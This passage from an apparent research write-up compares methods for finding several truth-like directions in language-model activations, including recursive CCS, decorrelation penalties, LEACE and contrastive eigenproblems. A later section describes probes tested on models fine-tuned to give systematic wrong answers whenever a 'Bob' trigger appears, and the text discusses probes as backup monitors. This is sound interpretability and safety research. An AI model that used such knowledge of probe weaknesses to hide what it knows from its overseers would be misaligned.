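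Mennen replied that resistance to a single ablation is a sign of non-linearity, not redundancy. He gave the example of x² + y², where x and y are independent. After ablating x, a researcher can still learn as much about this quantity from y as they could from x, but y is not a copy of x, because each contributes its own part. A probe that succeeds after an ablation can therefore have found either a duplicate or something new.

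The theorem applies to a set of labels regardless of how many features predict them, so the result of the difference-of-means ablation does not support Burns's suggestion that there was really just one truth-like feature. If truth and human opinion lay along separate axes and both predicted the labels, removing the difference of means would make the averages for the two labels equal on both axes. Another commenter demonstrated this with artificial data built to have two predictive dimensions, where the ablation again left no useful linear classifier.

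The theorem does not cover CCS, so we learn a little more from CCS's failure after the ablation. But an accuracy of 50% means only that the new probe matched the labels no better than chance. It could still have found a consistent feature unrelated to them.

Roger's experiment is good evidence that one run of CCS doesn't find all the accurate directions, but we can't infer much from it about how many features there are. Mennen's explanation seems the most likely for at least a large part of the result.

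### Penalties instead of exact right angles

Recursive CCS imposes a hard constraint, since the ablation forces each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. A soft constraint instead adds a term to the loss that grows as the directions move away from right angles. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, used one to train probes that extract sentence structure from BERT. Their term also pulls each direction towards length one, so training cannot lower the penalty by simply shrinking the probe's weights. They multiplied the term by 0.05, and a factor ten times smaller or larger led to the same results.

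Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, used a soft constraint to find several directions for truth. They trained labelled probes one after another on individual attention heads with this loss:

L = L_ce + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ᵢ |θᵢ·θⱼ| + μL₂

The first term, L_ce, is small when a probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second penalises every pair of probes whose weights are not orthogonal, and the third keeps the weights small. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.05 and μ to 0.0001 and normally trained three probes per head. To make the model more truthful, they added a weighted sum of the three directions to the head's activations while the model generated answers. Each direction had 37% of the weight of the one before.

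As the constraint tightened, fewer probes remained effective. This contrasts with the slow decline in Roger's experiment, though the two set-ups differ in several ways. One possible reason is that a single attention head works in a much smaller space than a whole layer, which leaves less room for copies of the same information.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the probes behaved differently by comparing which true answers were recognised by each of five probes on one head. Pairs closer to orthogonal generally had fewer of these answers in common. Burns had asked for this kind of measurement, but it covers only one head and is hard to interpret. A less accurate probe recognises fewer true answers, so the overlap could shrink even if all five were detecting the same feature with different amounts of noise.

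The orthogonal directions improved steering modestly. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using a combined score for truth and informativeness. The orthogonal directions raised this score from 29.6% to 36.7%. Training the probes on activations from varied positions in the answer raised it to 49.7%, and adding the orthogonal directions to that raised it only to 50.2%. Using more directions did not always help. Across several steering settings, the average score rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six. A variant that computed its directions directly from the training activations, much like a difference of means, reached 63.2% but disturbed the model's ordinary output more.

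An orthogonality penalty does not guarantee that probes capture independent features. In the two-number example, the axes are exactly orthogonal, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.99. This contradicts the later paper *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025), which trains several orthogonal probes per head and claims that orthogonality ensures each one captures independent, complementary features.

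### Evidence from newer models

The closest repetition of this search on a newer model uses labels. Ying and colleagues ran INLP in stages to find the truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B described earlier. They trained on all their domains together and removed five directions, then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, then searched each domain separately. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next four also did well in every domain. This looks like Roger's result in a much larger model, and it raises the same doubt about whether the directions are distinct features or copies of one.

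The directions from the final stage, by contrast, had high accuracy in their own domain and were near chance in the others. Ying and colleagues tested them outside the domain they came from, so their results could show a difference in function that Roger's accuracies could not. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with most of the domain-specific directions also slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with the one general direction they tested slightly reduced it.

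Ying and colleagues also measured how well the angle between two probes predicts whether a probe trained on one dataset will work on another. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in performance. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary explained 98%. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' linear outputs, so in the two-number example it is 0.99, while the ordinary cosine is 0. Their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can point in very different directions because they differ along dimensions where the activations barely vary.

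Results from a small model seem at first to contradict Roger's. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for truth in Qwen2.5-1.5B using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He took the direction in which the differences within pairs were largest overall. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction ranked a true statement above a false one 93.8% of the time, and adding the next direction, orthogonal to the first, gave 93.1%. On less familiar facts, adding the second direction raised the figure only from 79.2% to 79.5%.

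The results are compatible. In the two-number example, the difference between a true point and a false one lies close to the diagonal, so Vicidomini's method would find the diagonal first and leave only noise. The usefulness of a second orthogonal direction therefore depends heavily on how the researcher found the first. Also, unlike Roger's later directions, Vicidomini's second direction was not a probe trained to classify.

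However, one direction was not always enough. A direction that Vicidomini fitted to affirmative statements ranked them correctly 98.1% of the time, but it ranked negated statements correctly only 7.9% of the time, an almost complete reversal. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415, so they were not orthogonal.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes 100 runs of CCS on Google's Gemma 3 without the orthogonality rule. The researchers kept the 70 runs whose probes were right on at least 90% of held-out factual questions. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. Two probes that agree on short prompts may therefore disagree later in a conversation, so a test of whether two directions are functionally distinct should cover more than one context.

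### When to require right angles

Orthogonality suits questions about directions. Researchers can use recursive CCS to find out how many directions they can ablate in succession before a method fails, or to collect backup probes for a monitor. Orthogonality can also separate features if the activations vary equally in all directions, because orthogonal directions then have uncorrelated outputs. The results of Ying and colleagues show that language-model activations are usually far from meeting this condition. Researchers who still want to use right angles need further data on which the candidate features would produce different outputs.

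On ordinary activations, the rule can make a search overcount features, by returning copies of one, or undercount them. To see how it can undercount, suppose one axis carries truth, t, and the other carries human opinion, h. Both take the values 1 and −1, and they agree on 90% of questions. Their sum then varies more than either feature alone, so the first search might return the diagonal. The remaining direction carries t − h, which is zero wherever the two agree. A probe along this direction can't distinguish the answers in 90% of the pairs, so its loss is close to that of a constant output. The search would stop after finding one mixture of the two features, without isolating either.

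Burns suggested a change that would at least reduce the copies. The researcher sorts the texts by CCS's answers and computes the difference between the two groups' average activations, which needs no labels. Burns proposed this difference as a way to find a better direction, but the recursive search could also remove it instead of the probe's own direction. In the example with one feature s, this would remove the diagonal and correctly end the search after one round. With truth and human opinion, it would remove both the feature already found and the part of the other feature that is correlated with it.

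## Penalising correlation with earlier finds

Burns's original suggestion was to keep the outputs of successive probes uncorrelated, not to set their weights at right angles. He gave no formula, so anyone who wants to run the search has to write the loss and choose its settings. The most direct version adds a decorrelation penalty to the CCS loss. For the n-th probe, with all earlier probes fixed, it is

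Lₙ = average over pairs of [(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²] + λ(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ₋₁²)

The square brackets contain the consistency and confidence terms. Each ρₖ is the correlation over the dataset between the new probe's outputs and probe k's, that is, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a given correlation.

The penalty squares the correlations because CCS doesn't determine the sign of a feature. A second probe could return the first feature with "true" and "false" swapped, which gives a correlation of −1. Without the square, that probe would get a lower loss than one that found a new feature. The penalty uses correlation instead of covariance because a probe could reduce its covariance with the others just by making all its outputs less variable.

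### Choosing the settings

The researcher can correlate either the probes' raw scores, θ·a, or their probabilities. Raw scores make the mathematics simpler, but a few extreme texts can dominate their correlation. Suppose that, on 99 of 100 pairs, two probes both give 1 to the first half and −1 to the second. On the last pair, one probe gives 10 and −10 and the other gives −10 and 10. The correlation between their scores is −0.005, so the penalty would be almost zero, although they disagree on only one pair. The correlation between their probabilities is 0.91.

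Burns described finding the features one after another. The first probe then learns whatever is most prominent, and its errors carry over to the later probes. *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* (Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes the same dependence in a method that learns principal components in order, where the first component must be roughly right before the method can start learning the second. The alternative is to train all the probes together and penalise the correlation between each pair. No probe then has priority, but the researcher has to choose the number of probes before knowing how many features there are.

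The right value of λ depends on how strongly the features are correlated. Suppose the first feature has a CCS loss of 0.02, and a second has a CCS loss of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first. With the penalty, the total loss is 0.02 + λ for a copy of the first feature, 0.08 + 0.64λ for the second feature, and 0.20 for a probe with a constant output, if the researcher counts that probe as uncorrelated with everything. The second feature has the lowest loss of the three only when λ is between about 0.17 and 0.19. If the correlation were 0.3, any λ between about 0.07 and 1.3 would work. Since the researcher doesn't know the correlation in advance, it seems safer to try many values of λ and keep a new probe only if its CCS loss, without the penalty, is clearly below 0.20 on held-out pairs.

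Estimating a single correlation does not take much data. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from M independent pairs is typically off by about 1/√M, or 0.04 for the 600 questions on which Burns and colleagues usually trained. This is precise enough to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.99. Extra wordings of the same questions help less than new questions would, because the wordings are not independent.

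Overfitting is a bigger problem. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 entries, so with 600 pairs the optimiser can find weights whose outputs are uncorrelated with the first probe's on the training pairs but still correlated on new ones. Roger had already found overfitting in ordinary CCS. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he recommends more data or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) than Burns and colleagues used. Removing their mild regularisation made the held-out loss much worse. The researcher should therefore measure the correlations on held-out pairs as well.

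### Why uncorrelated is not the same as orthogonal

For raw scores, we can work out exactly which directions the penalty allows. Let v be the direction of the first probe and w that of the second. Their scores are v·a and w·a, which are weighted sums of the activations. The covariance of two weighted sums depends on the covariance of every two entries of a. These covariances form a table called the covariance matrix, Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of activations i and j. In matrix notation,

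Cov(v·a, w·a) = vᵀΣw = w·(Σv)

The scores are therefore uncorrelated exactly when w is orthogonal to Σv, but recursive CCS requires w to be orthogonal to v. These conditions are equivalent when v is a principal component, because Σv then points along v. They are equivalent for every v if the activations vary equally in all directions. The appendix of *LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, makes the same point and gives the standard fix, whitening, which transforms the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

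In the earlier example with two noisy copies of one feature, s, the rows of Σ are (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). If the first probe uses the first axis, v = (1, 0), then Σv = (1.01, 1), which is almost the diagonal. The only direction orthogonal to it is proportional to (1, −1.01), and its score is

(s + e₁) − 1.01(s + e₂) = −0.01s + e₁ − 1.01e₂

Almost all of s cancels out. The correlation between this score and s has a magnitude of only about 0.07, and with normally distributed noise the probe would be right about 53% of the time. The search would correctly stop after one feature.

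A small change to recursive CCS makes the raw scores exactly uncorrelated. The ablation step removes the direction of Σd instead of d. The researcher only has to estimate Σd, which lists the covariance between each activation and the probe's score and has 8,192 entries for Llama 3.3 70B. The whole of Σ is much larger. As Kompella and colleagues note, a covariance matrix for n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 separate values, which is about 34 million for the same model.

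The same reasoning explains why removing the difference of means worked so well in Roger's experiment. Let z be a label that is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, let q be the share of true statements, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the true and false statements. The average of a times z is qμ₁. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages, q(qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀), gives

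Cov(a, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

A direction's score is therefore uncorrelated with the labels exactly when the direction is orthogonal to the difference of means, so removing that difference leaves only such scores. Burns suggests taking the difference between the two groups into which CCS sorts the texts. Removing this difference likewise removes whatever is correlated with the probe's yes-or-no decisions, and removing Σd removes whatever is correlated with the probe's scores.

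*LEACE* extends the result to any number of classes and to continuous quantities such as a probe's score. After the edit, no linear regression on the activations can predict the score better than a constant. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE computes the one that changes the activations least. It whitens the activations, removes the part correlated with the target, then undoes the whitening. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

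LEACE has no advantage over ablating Σd if the search only trains more linear probes, because the probes can produce exactly the same scores after either edit. The choice of edit matters if the researcher puts the edited activations back into the network to see how its behaviour changes.

### Two features that usually agree

The penalty works well for excluding copies of earlier features, but it can also exclude a distinct feature. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ each take the values 1 and −1 equally often and agree on 90% of inputs, as truth and human opinion might on everyday questions. Their correlation is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they differ, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

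Suppose the first probe reads f₁ perfectly and the researcher requires the second probe's decisions to be uncorrelated with the first's. The second probe must then differ from f₁ on half of all inputs. Since f₂ differs from f₁ on only 10%, the second probe must differ from f₂ on at least 40%, so a strict penalty on decisions rules out f₂. Nearly the same is true of a penalty on probabilities, because the confidence term pushes them towards 0 and 1.

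A strict penalty on raw scores does less damage because it allows f₂ − 0.8f₁, the part of f₂ that f₁ does not predict.

| f₁ | f₂ | Share of inputs | f₂ − 0.8f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |

This remainder always has the same sign as f₂, so without noise it would still classify every input correctly. But where the features agree, its size is only 0.2, so a small amount of noise can flip its sign. If the activations carry each feature with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, the best uncorrelated probe matches f₂ on about 95% of inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it matches f₂ on only 79%, while a probe along f₂'s own direction would still match on more than 99.9%.

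Training both probes together would spread the distortion between them. For example, 1.49f₁ − 0.75f₂ and 1.49f₂ − 0.75f₁ are also uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.89 with its main feature. When all scores are scaled to the same variance, these two probes' scores where the features agree are more than twice as large as the remainder's, so noise is less likely to flip their sign. This favours joint training when the researcher expects correlated features.

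The remainder is also not independent of f₁, even though the two are uncorrelated. If we pick one input where f₁ is 1 and another where it is −1, the remainder is higher for the first in 81% of cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns more generally that a linear score can still be useful for ranking inputs from two groups after the group averages are made equal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* distinguishes such covariance rules from methods based on prediction.

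One example in that 2026 paper is RLACE, which simultaneously trains a linear predictor to recover a property and an edit to prevent the predictor from recovering it.

Weaker correlations seem to do less harm. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, although gender and profession are related. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a later method that removes one property while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second property. But SPLINCE needs labels for the second property, which an unlabelled search doesn't have.

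A better remedy is to change the dataset, because the correlation depends on which inputs it contains. Two balanced features have a correlation of 0.5 if they agree on 75% of inputs, and zero if they agree on half. If the features disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, the researcher could keep those 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the others. On this smaller set, the penalty on f₂ would be zero.

The researcher can find the disagreements without labels by using the second probe from a first attempt. The remainder is nine times as large where the features differ as where they agree, so the researcher collects the inputs with the largest scores and retrains both probes on the new mixture.

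This selection can also make two probes look unrelated when the second is only a noisy copy of the first, because the two disagree where the noise happens to be large, and the dataset would be full of such inputs. Choosing new inputs by their content is safer. For example, popular misconceptions separate truth from common opinion, and the stories of Zhu and colleagues separate an observer's view from a character's.

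### Evidence from similar searches

None of the CCS studies discussed so far tested a decorrelation penalty. Roger's experiment comes closest, but it required directions to be at right angles instead of penalising correlation. Zhu and colleagues' stories would suit a direct test, because a researcher could change how often the two views agree by varying how often the character misses the event. For now, the evidence comes from other kinds of search.

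Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, studied datasets in which several features predict the labels equally well. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can fit the labels by recognising either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers, called heads, on top of a shared network. Each head has to fit the labels, and a penalty pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset, which includes cases where the features don't occur together, such as cows on sand.

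The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, the number of bits of information that one prediction gives about the other. Lee and colleagues chose this over rewarding disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees completely while using the same feature. For yes-or-no predictions, mutual information is zero exactly when the correlation is zero, so penalising mutual information would not solve the problem of features that usually agree. In the example with 90% agreement, f₁ and f₂ share 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two copies. DivDis relies on the unlabelled dataset to break the correlation.

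In one test, the labelled photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the unlabelled ones included all four combinations. DivDis with two heads, using 16 labels to choose the better head, reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination. Two independently trained classifiers reached 34.8% when combined, and 36.0% when labels were used to choose the better one. This is good evidence that training with a penalty on outputs can find a feature that independent training runs miss.

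The results are less encouraging for a search that has to find every feature. Lee and colleagues also made collages of four images, any one of which could predict the label in the training data. With four heads, the best accuracies on the four features were 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. The last is barely above chance, although the reported upper bound for that feature was 68.7%. With two heads, accuracy on the three harder features was lower.

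We also can't infer the number of features from the number of heads. On a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 linear heads spread out over the whole range of boundaries that fitted the labels. The penalty weight also varied widely, from 10 in most experiments to 1,000 in one language experiment. Lee and colleagues found that they could choose it well for the bird photographs using only accuracy on held-out labelled data. A search without labels would have to use something like the held-out CCS loss instead, and it is unclear whether this would work as well.

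Slow feature analysis is an older method that makes decorrelation an exact requirement. It looks for functions of a changing signal, such as video from a robot's camera, whose outputs change as slowly as possible. Each function's output must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and must be uncorrelated with the outputs of the functions found before it. The method optimises slowness where CCS optimises consistency, and the fixed variance excludes constant outputs, which is part of what the confidence term does in CCS. *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (2012) notes that researchers settled for decorrelation because full statistical independence is hard to achieve.

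When the functions are linear combinations of known quantities, slow feature analysis needs no λ and no random starts. It whitens the data and then solves an eigenproblem, which gives all the uncorrelated solutions in order of slowness, with no risk of stopping at a poor one. Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem allows a similar approach for CCS.

*AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) searched for quantities that stay constant as a physical system evolves. Hänni later proposed looking for such quantities inside a trained network, but Liu and colleagues worked directly from the equations of motion. They represented each candidate quantity with a small neural network and trained it so that its gradient, the direction in which its value rises fastest, was at right angles to the system's motion. A quantity that meets this condition everywhere stays constant.

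Retraining from different random starts often gave highly correlated quantities. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several networks together, penalising the squared cosine between each pair of networks' gradients. They gave this penalty a weight of only 0.02 and counted the independent quantities afterwards. For a planet orbiting the sun, they trained four networks and correctly found three conserved quantities: energy, angular momentum and the orientation of the orbit. They report finding the correct number for every system they tested.

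For linear probes, the gradient is the list of weights, so this penalty would only push the weight vectors towards right angles and would let copies through. The separate count is more useful. Liu and colleagues require only that none of the functions can be computed from the others, which is weaker than requiring zero correlation. In the linear case, they suggest counting the independent directions in which the functions' outputs vary together. When they applied a similar count to gradients, they ignored any direction with less than 1% of the total variation.

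With that threshold on the outputs, the two noisy copies count as one feature, because the smaller direction holds only 0.5% of their variance. The two features that agree on 90% of inputs count as two, because the smaller direction holds 10%. A mild penalty followed by such a count could therefore keep a feature that strict decorrelation would exclude. But the threshold has to suit the noise. If the noise in the copies were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the smaller direction would hold about 4%, and the copies would count as two features.

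## Solving for all consistent directions at once

Training probes one after another carries errors from early probes into later ones, and the result can depend on where the optimiser starts. Schouten and Bloem replace this search with a matrix calculation, which they call a contrastive eigenproblem. They based it on their ablation of the CCS loss, which suggested that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be very small relative to the scores themselves. The calculation ranks a full set of directions by how well they meet this condition. The same data always give the same directions, except that the sign of each may flip.

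Let X⁺ be a matrix with one row per pair, containing the centred activations of the "Yes" text, and let X⁻ contain those of the "No" text. Schouten and Bloem combine them into a sum matrix and a difference matrix:

C = X⁺ + X⁻

D = X⁺ − X⁻

A feature that flips within every pair, as truth does, cancels out in C and doubles in D. The reverse happens to a feature that both halves share, such as the topic of the question.

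Suppose a direction w gives the two halves of a pair scores of u and v. The ratio form compares the size of their sum with the size of the scores themselves, adding up over all pairs:

R(w) = Σ(u + v)² / Σ(u² + v²)

If w reads a feature that flips sign between the two halves, the scores might be 3 and −3, which sum to zero, so R = 0. If the halves share the feature, the scores might both be 3, so R = 36/18 = 2. For noise that is unrelated between the halves, R is about 1, because (u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv and the products uv average out to about zero.

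The difference form subtracts instead of dividing, and compares only directions of length one:

S(w) = Σ(u − v)² − Σ(u² + v²) = −2Σuv

| Scores on the two halves | Ratio form, R | Difference form, S per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Unrelated | about 1 | about 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | −18 |

A consistent direction has a low R and a high S. The ratio form gives a faint feature and a prominent one the same score if both flip perfectly, while the difference form ranks the prominent one far higher.

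### Why one calculation returns a whole list

S(w) equals wᵀMw, where M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) is a symmetric matrix. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M stretches it. By a standard theorem, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the highest S. The next eigenvector has the highest S among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on through every dimension. The difference form therefore chooses directions by the same rule as recursive CCS, but without training any probes.

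The ratio form solves a slightly different equation:

CᵀCw = λXᵀXw

Here X stacks the rows of X⁺ on top of those of X⁻, and λ is the value of R for the solution w. Any two solutions w₁ and w₂ satisfy w₁ᵀXᵀXw₂ = 0, so their scores are uncorrelated over the dataset because the activations are centred. The second solution is the most consistent direction whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the first. Burns suggested finding successive decorrelated probes. This method does that exactly for raw scores, using relative consistency instead of the CCS loss.

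Both forms handle copies of a feature well. In the earlier example of two noisy copies of one feature, the ratio form gives the diagonal an R of 0.005 and the remaining direction an R of 1. It finds one consistent direction, whereas recursive CCS could return two.

Correlated features are harder to separate. In the earlier example, truth, t, and human opinion, h, lie on separate axes and agree on 90% of questions. If independent noise of variance 0.01 is added to each, the ratio form returns t + h with R = 0.006 and t − h with R = 0.05. Both values are close to zero, which correctly suggests two features, but each direction mixes truth with opinion. The difference form returns the same mixtures with scores of 3.6 and 0.4 per pair, so a researcher might dismiss the second as minor. With either form, the two directions span a plane that contains both features, but separating the features requires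 further information.

The ratio form also overfits easily. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, some directions make the two scores cancel in every training pair by chance. With 500 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, about 500 independent directions have an R of exactly zero on the training data while still giving non-zero scores. To reduce overfitting, the researcher can collect more pairs or keep only the main principal components before solving. In both cases, the researcher should also measure R on held-out pairs, because directions that fit the training data by chance will no longer have an R near zero.

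### Accuracy against CCS

Schouten and Bloem compared both forms with 30 runs of CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They also included the simpler method of Burns and colleagues, which takes the top principal component of D. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar and colleagues, calls this method "contrastive representation clustering, top principal component" (CRC-TPC). The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, using only the first direction from each method.

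| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Ratio form | Difference form | CRC-TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews, answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92, 92, 92 | 94 | 93 | 56 |
| Product reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 93 | 93 | 53 |

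Where CCS gave stable results, the eigenproblems had almost exactly the same accuracy. Where CCS depended on its starting point, their accuracy was generally between that of its worst and best runs. On SNLI at the answer token, both were less accurate than the median CCS run. The eigenproblems therefore remove the dependence on random starts, but they are no more accurate than a good run of CCS.

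CRC-TPC failed at the full stop on three datasets, including the cities. A formula that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used to analyse the method helps to explain why:

Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2Cov(u, v)

CRC-TPC maximises the left-hand side. The last term on the right, which the difference form maximises, is larger when the scores move in opposite directions. The first two terms increase with any variance in the scores. If the scores have a variance of 1, the total is 4 for a feature that flips and 2 for unrelated noise. A noisy direction with more than twice the variance of truth would therefore come first. Truth was often a later component. The fourth component reached 94% on the comparisons, and the second reached 92% on the product reviews.

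### Adding other terms

In 2024 EleutherAI published a more general version called VINC-S, whose first author, Nora Belrose, had earlier suggested recursive CCS. It scores a direction by a weighted sum of four terms:

- Variance: how much the scores vary between questions, as in the first two terms above.
- Invariance: a penalty on differences between the scores of paraphrases of the same statement.
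- Negative covariance: the last term in the formula above.
- Supervision: the squared gap between the average scores of true and false examples, for researchers who have some trusted labels.

Each term can be written as wᵀAw for some matrix A, so the best direction is again the top eigenvector of a single matrix. VINC-S applies the variance and covariance terms to averages over paraphrases. Weighting these two terms equally gives CRC-TPC, using only negative covariance gives the difference form, and using only supervision gives the difference of means.

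EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it mentions "Alice". The team trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a uniform template around the paraphrases, the best VINC-S settings averaged 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. The team considered the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful.

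In these tests, variance helped and negative covariance hurt, which is evidence against the difference form. Schouten and Bloem found the opposite at the full stop, where CRC-TPC failed because of its variance terms. The two experiments are hard to compare, since EleutherAI tested how well a probe generalizes to untruthful contexts and all the effects were small. Neither set of weights seems safe to choose in advance.

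In a third experiment, described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used many directions instead of one, combining the scores of up to 256 principal components of D in Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked the model whether political statements were factually correct, every method they tested, including CCS, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, except the ensembles of principal components. However, the ensembles did not work reliably on other datasets. On mathematics problems where the prompt included a professor's suggested answer, rescaling all the components to equal variance made the ensembles worse. This suggests that a direction's variance can be useful information, which the ratio form discards.

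### Reading the eigenvalues

CCS returns a probe even when the pairs differ in several ways, and its output gives little indication of this. The eigenvalues of the difference form can be used to check for it. If the pairs isolate one contrasting feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for the product reviews. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and for SNLI the eigenvalues were spread more evenly. They were consistently more spread out on the datasets where CCS gave unstable results.

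A single large eigenvalue is weaker evidence of a single feature than it looks, because the difference form gives higher scores to more prominent features. In the example with truth and human opinion, the data contained two features, but the first score was nine times the second. Counting features from the eigenvalues also requires a cut-off.

COPA is an example of how a researcher can use the list. Each question offers two possible causes or effects of an event, and the two texts in a pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". The top direction of the difference form predicted the right choice with only 53% accuracy, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores to find out what the direction tracked instead.

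| Event | Option with the higher score | Option with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A host served dinner to his guests | His guests went hungry (3.23) | His guests were gracious (−2.25) |
| A scientist conducted an experiment | She fabricated her data (3.91) | She validated her theory (−2.94) |
| A smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.06) | I lit a candle (−2.18) |

The unpleasant option scores higher each time. Plausibility doesn't explain this, because the burnt dinner is the more likely cause of the alarm, but the hungry guests are the less likely result of the dinner. When neither option is especially pleasant or unpleasant, the scores are close to zero. For example, after someone pushed the gas pedal, the option that the car accelerated scored 0.04 and the option that its door opened scored 0.33, although the first is far more plausible.

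The second direction predicted the right choice with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of the 30 CCS runs. COPA has only 500 questions, and on a test set of 200, the size Burns and colleagues used, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between 70% and 68% means little, but 70% is far above guessing. More usefully, the truth-like direction came second on a short list, although recognising it still took labels. A researcher using CCS would have had to recognise one good run among 30.

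The ordinary principal components of D gave a similar result. On COPA, the first scored 54% and the second 71%. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, they scored 49% and 68%, while the best CCS run scored 61%. The evidence that the top COPA direction tracks sentiment is weaker because it comes from reading examples, not from scoring the direction against sentiment labels.

Another response is to remove unwanted features before the search. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues group similar pairs and normalise the activations within each group. Schouten and Bloem report that this improved CCS and CRC-TPC in various settings. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer.

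### Truth and polarity in a shared subspace

A researcher can also build a dataset with several contrasting features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, varying the country and whether the statement contains "not". These versions differ in three properties:

| Statement | True | City and country match | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
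| Paris is in Italy | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | no | no |

Each property has two "yes" values and two "no" values, so all three properties cancel out in the sum of the four activations. Schouten and Bloem used this sum as C and solved the difference form as before. All four versions need to share one average for centring, because each property is constant within a version and centring the versions separately would delete all three.

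On held-out cities, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the city and country match, which is the truth of the statement with any "not" removed. The third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. Pairs alone would not have been enough because, as the table shows, truth and matching have identical values for the first two statements, so no search could distinguish them.

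The experiment replicates a result from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who used labels. They approximated the activations of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it points the opposite way. The product τp is 1 exactly when the city and country match, so t_P corresponds to Schouten and Bloem's second direction. Polarity does not appear as a third direction because Bürger and colleagues subtracted separate averages for affirmative and negated datasets.

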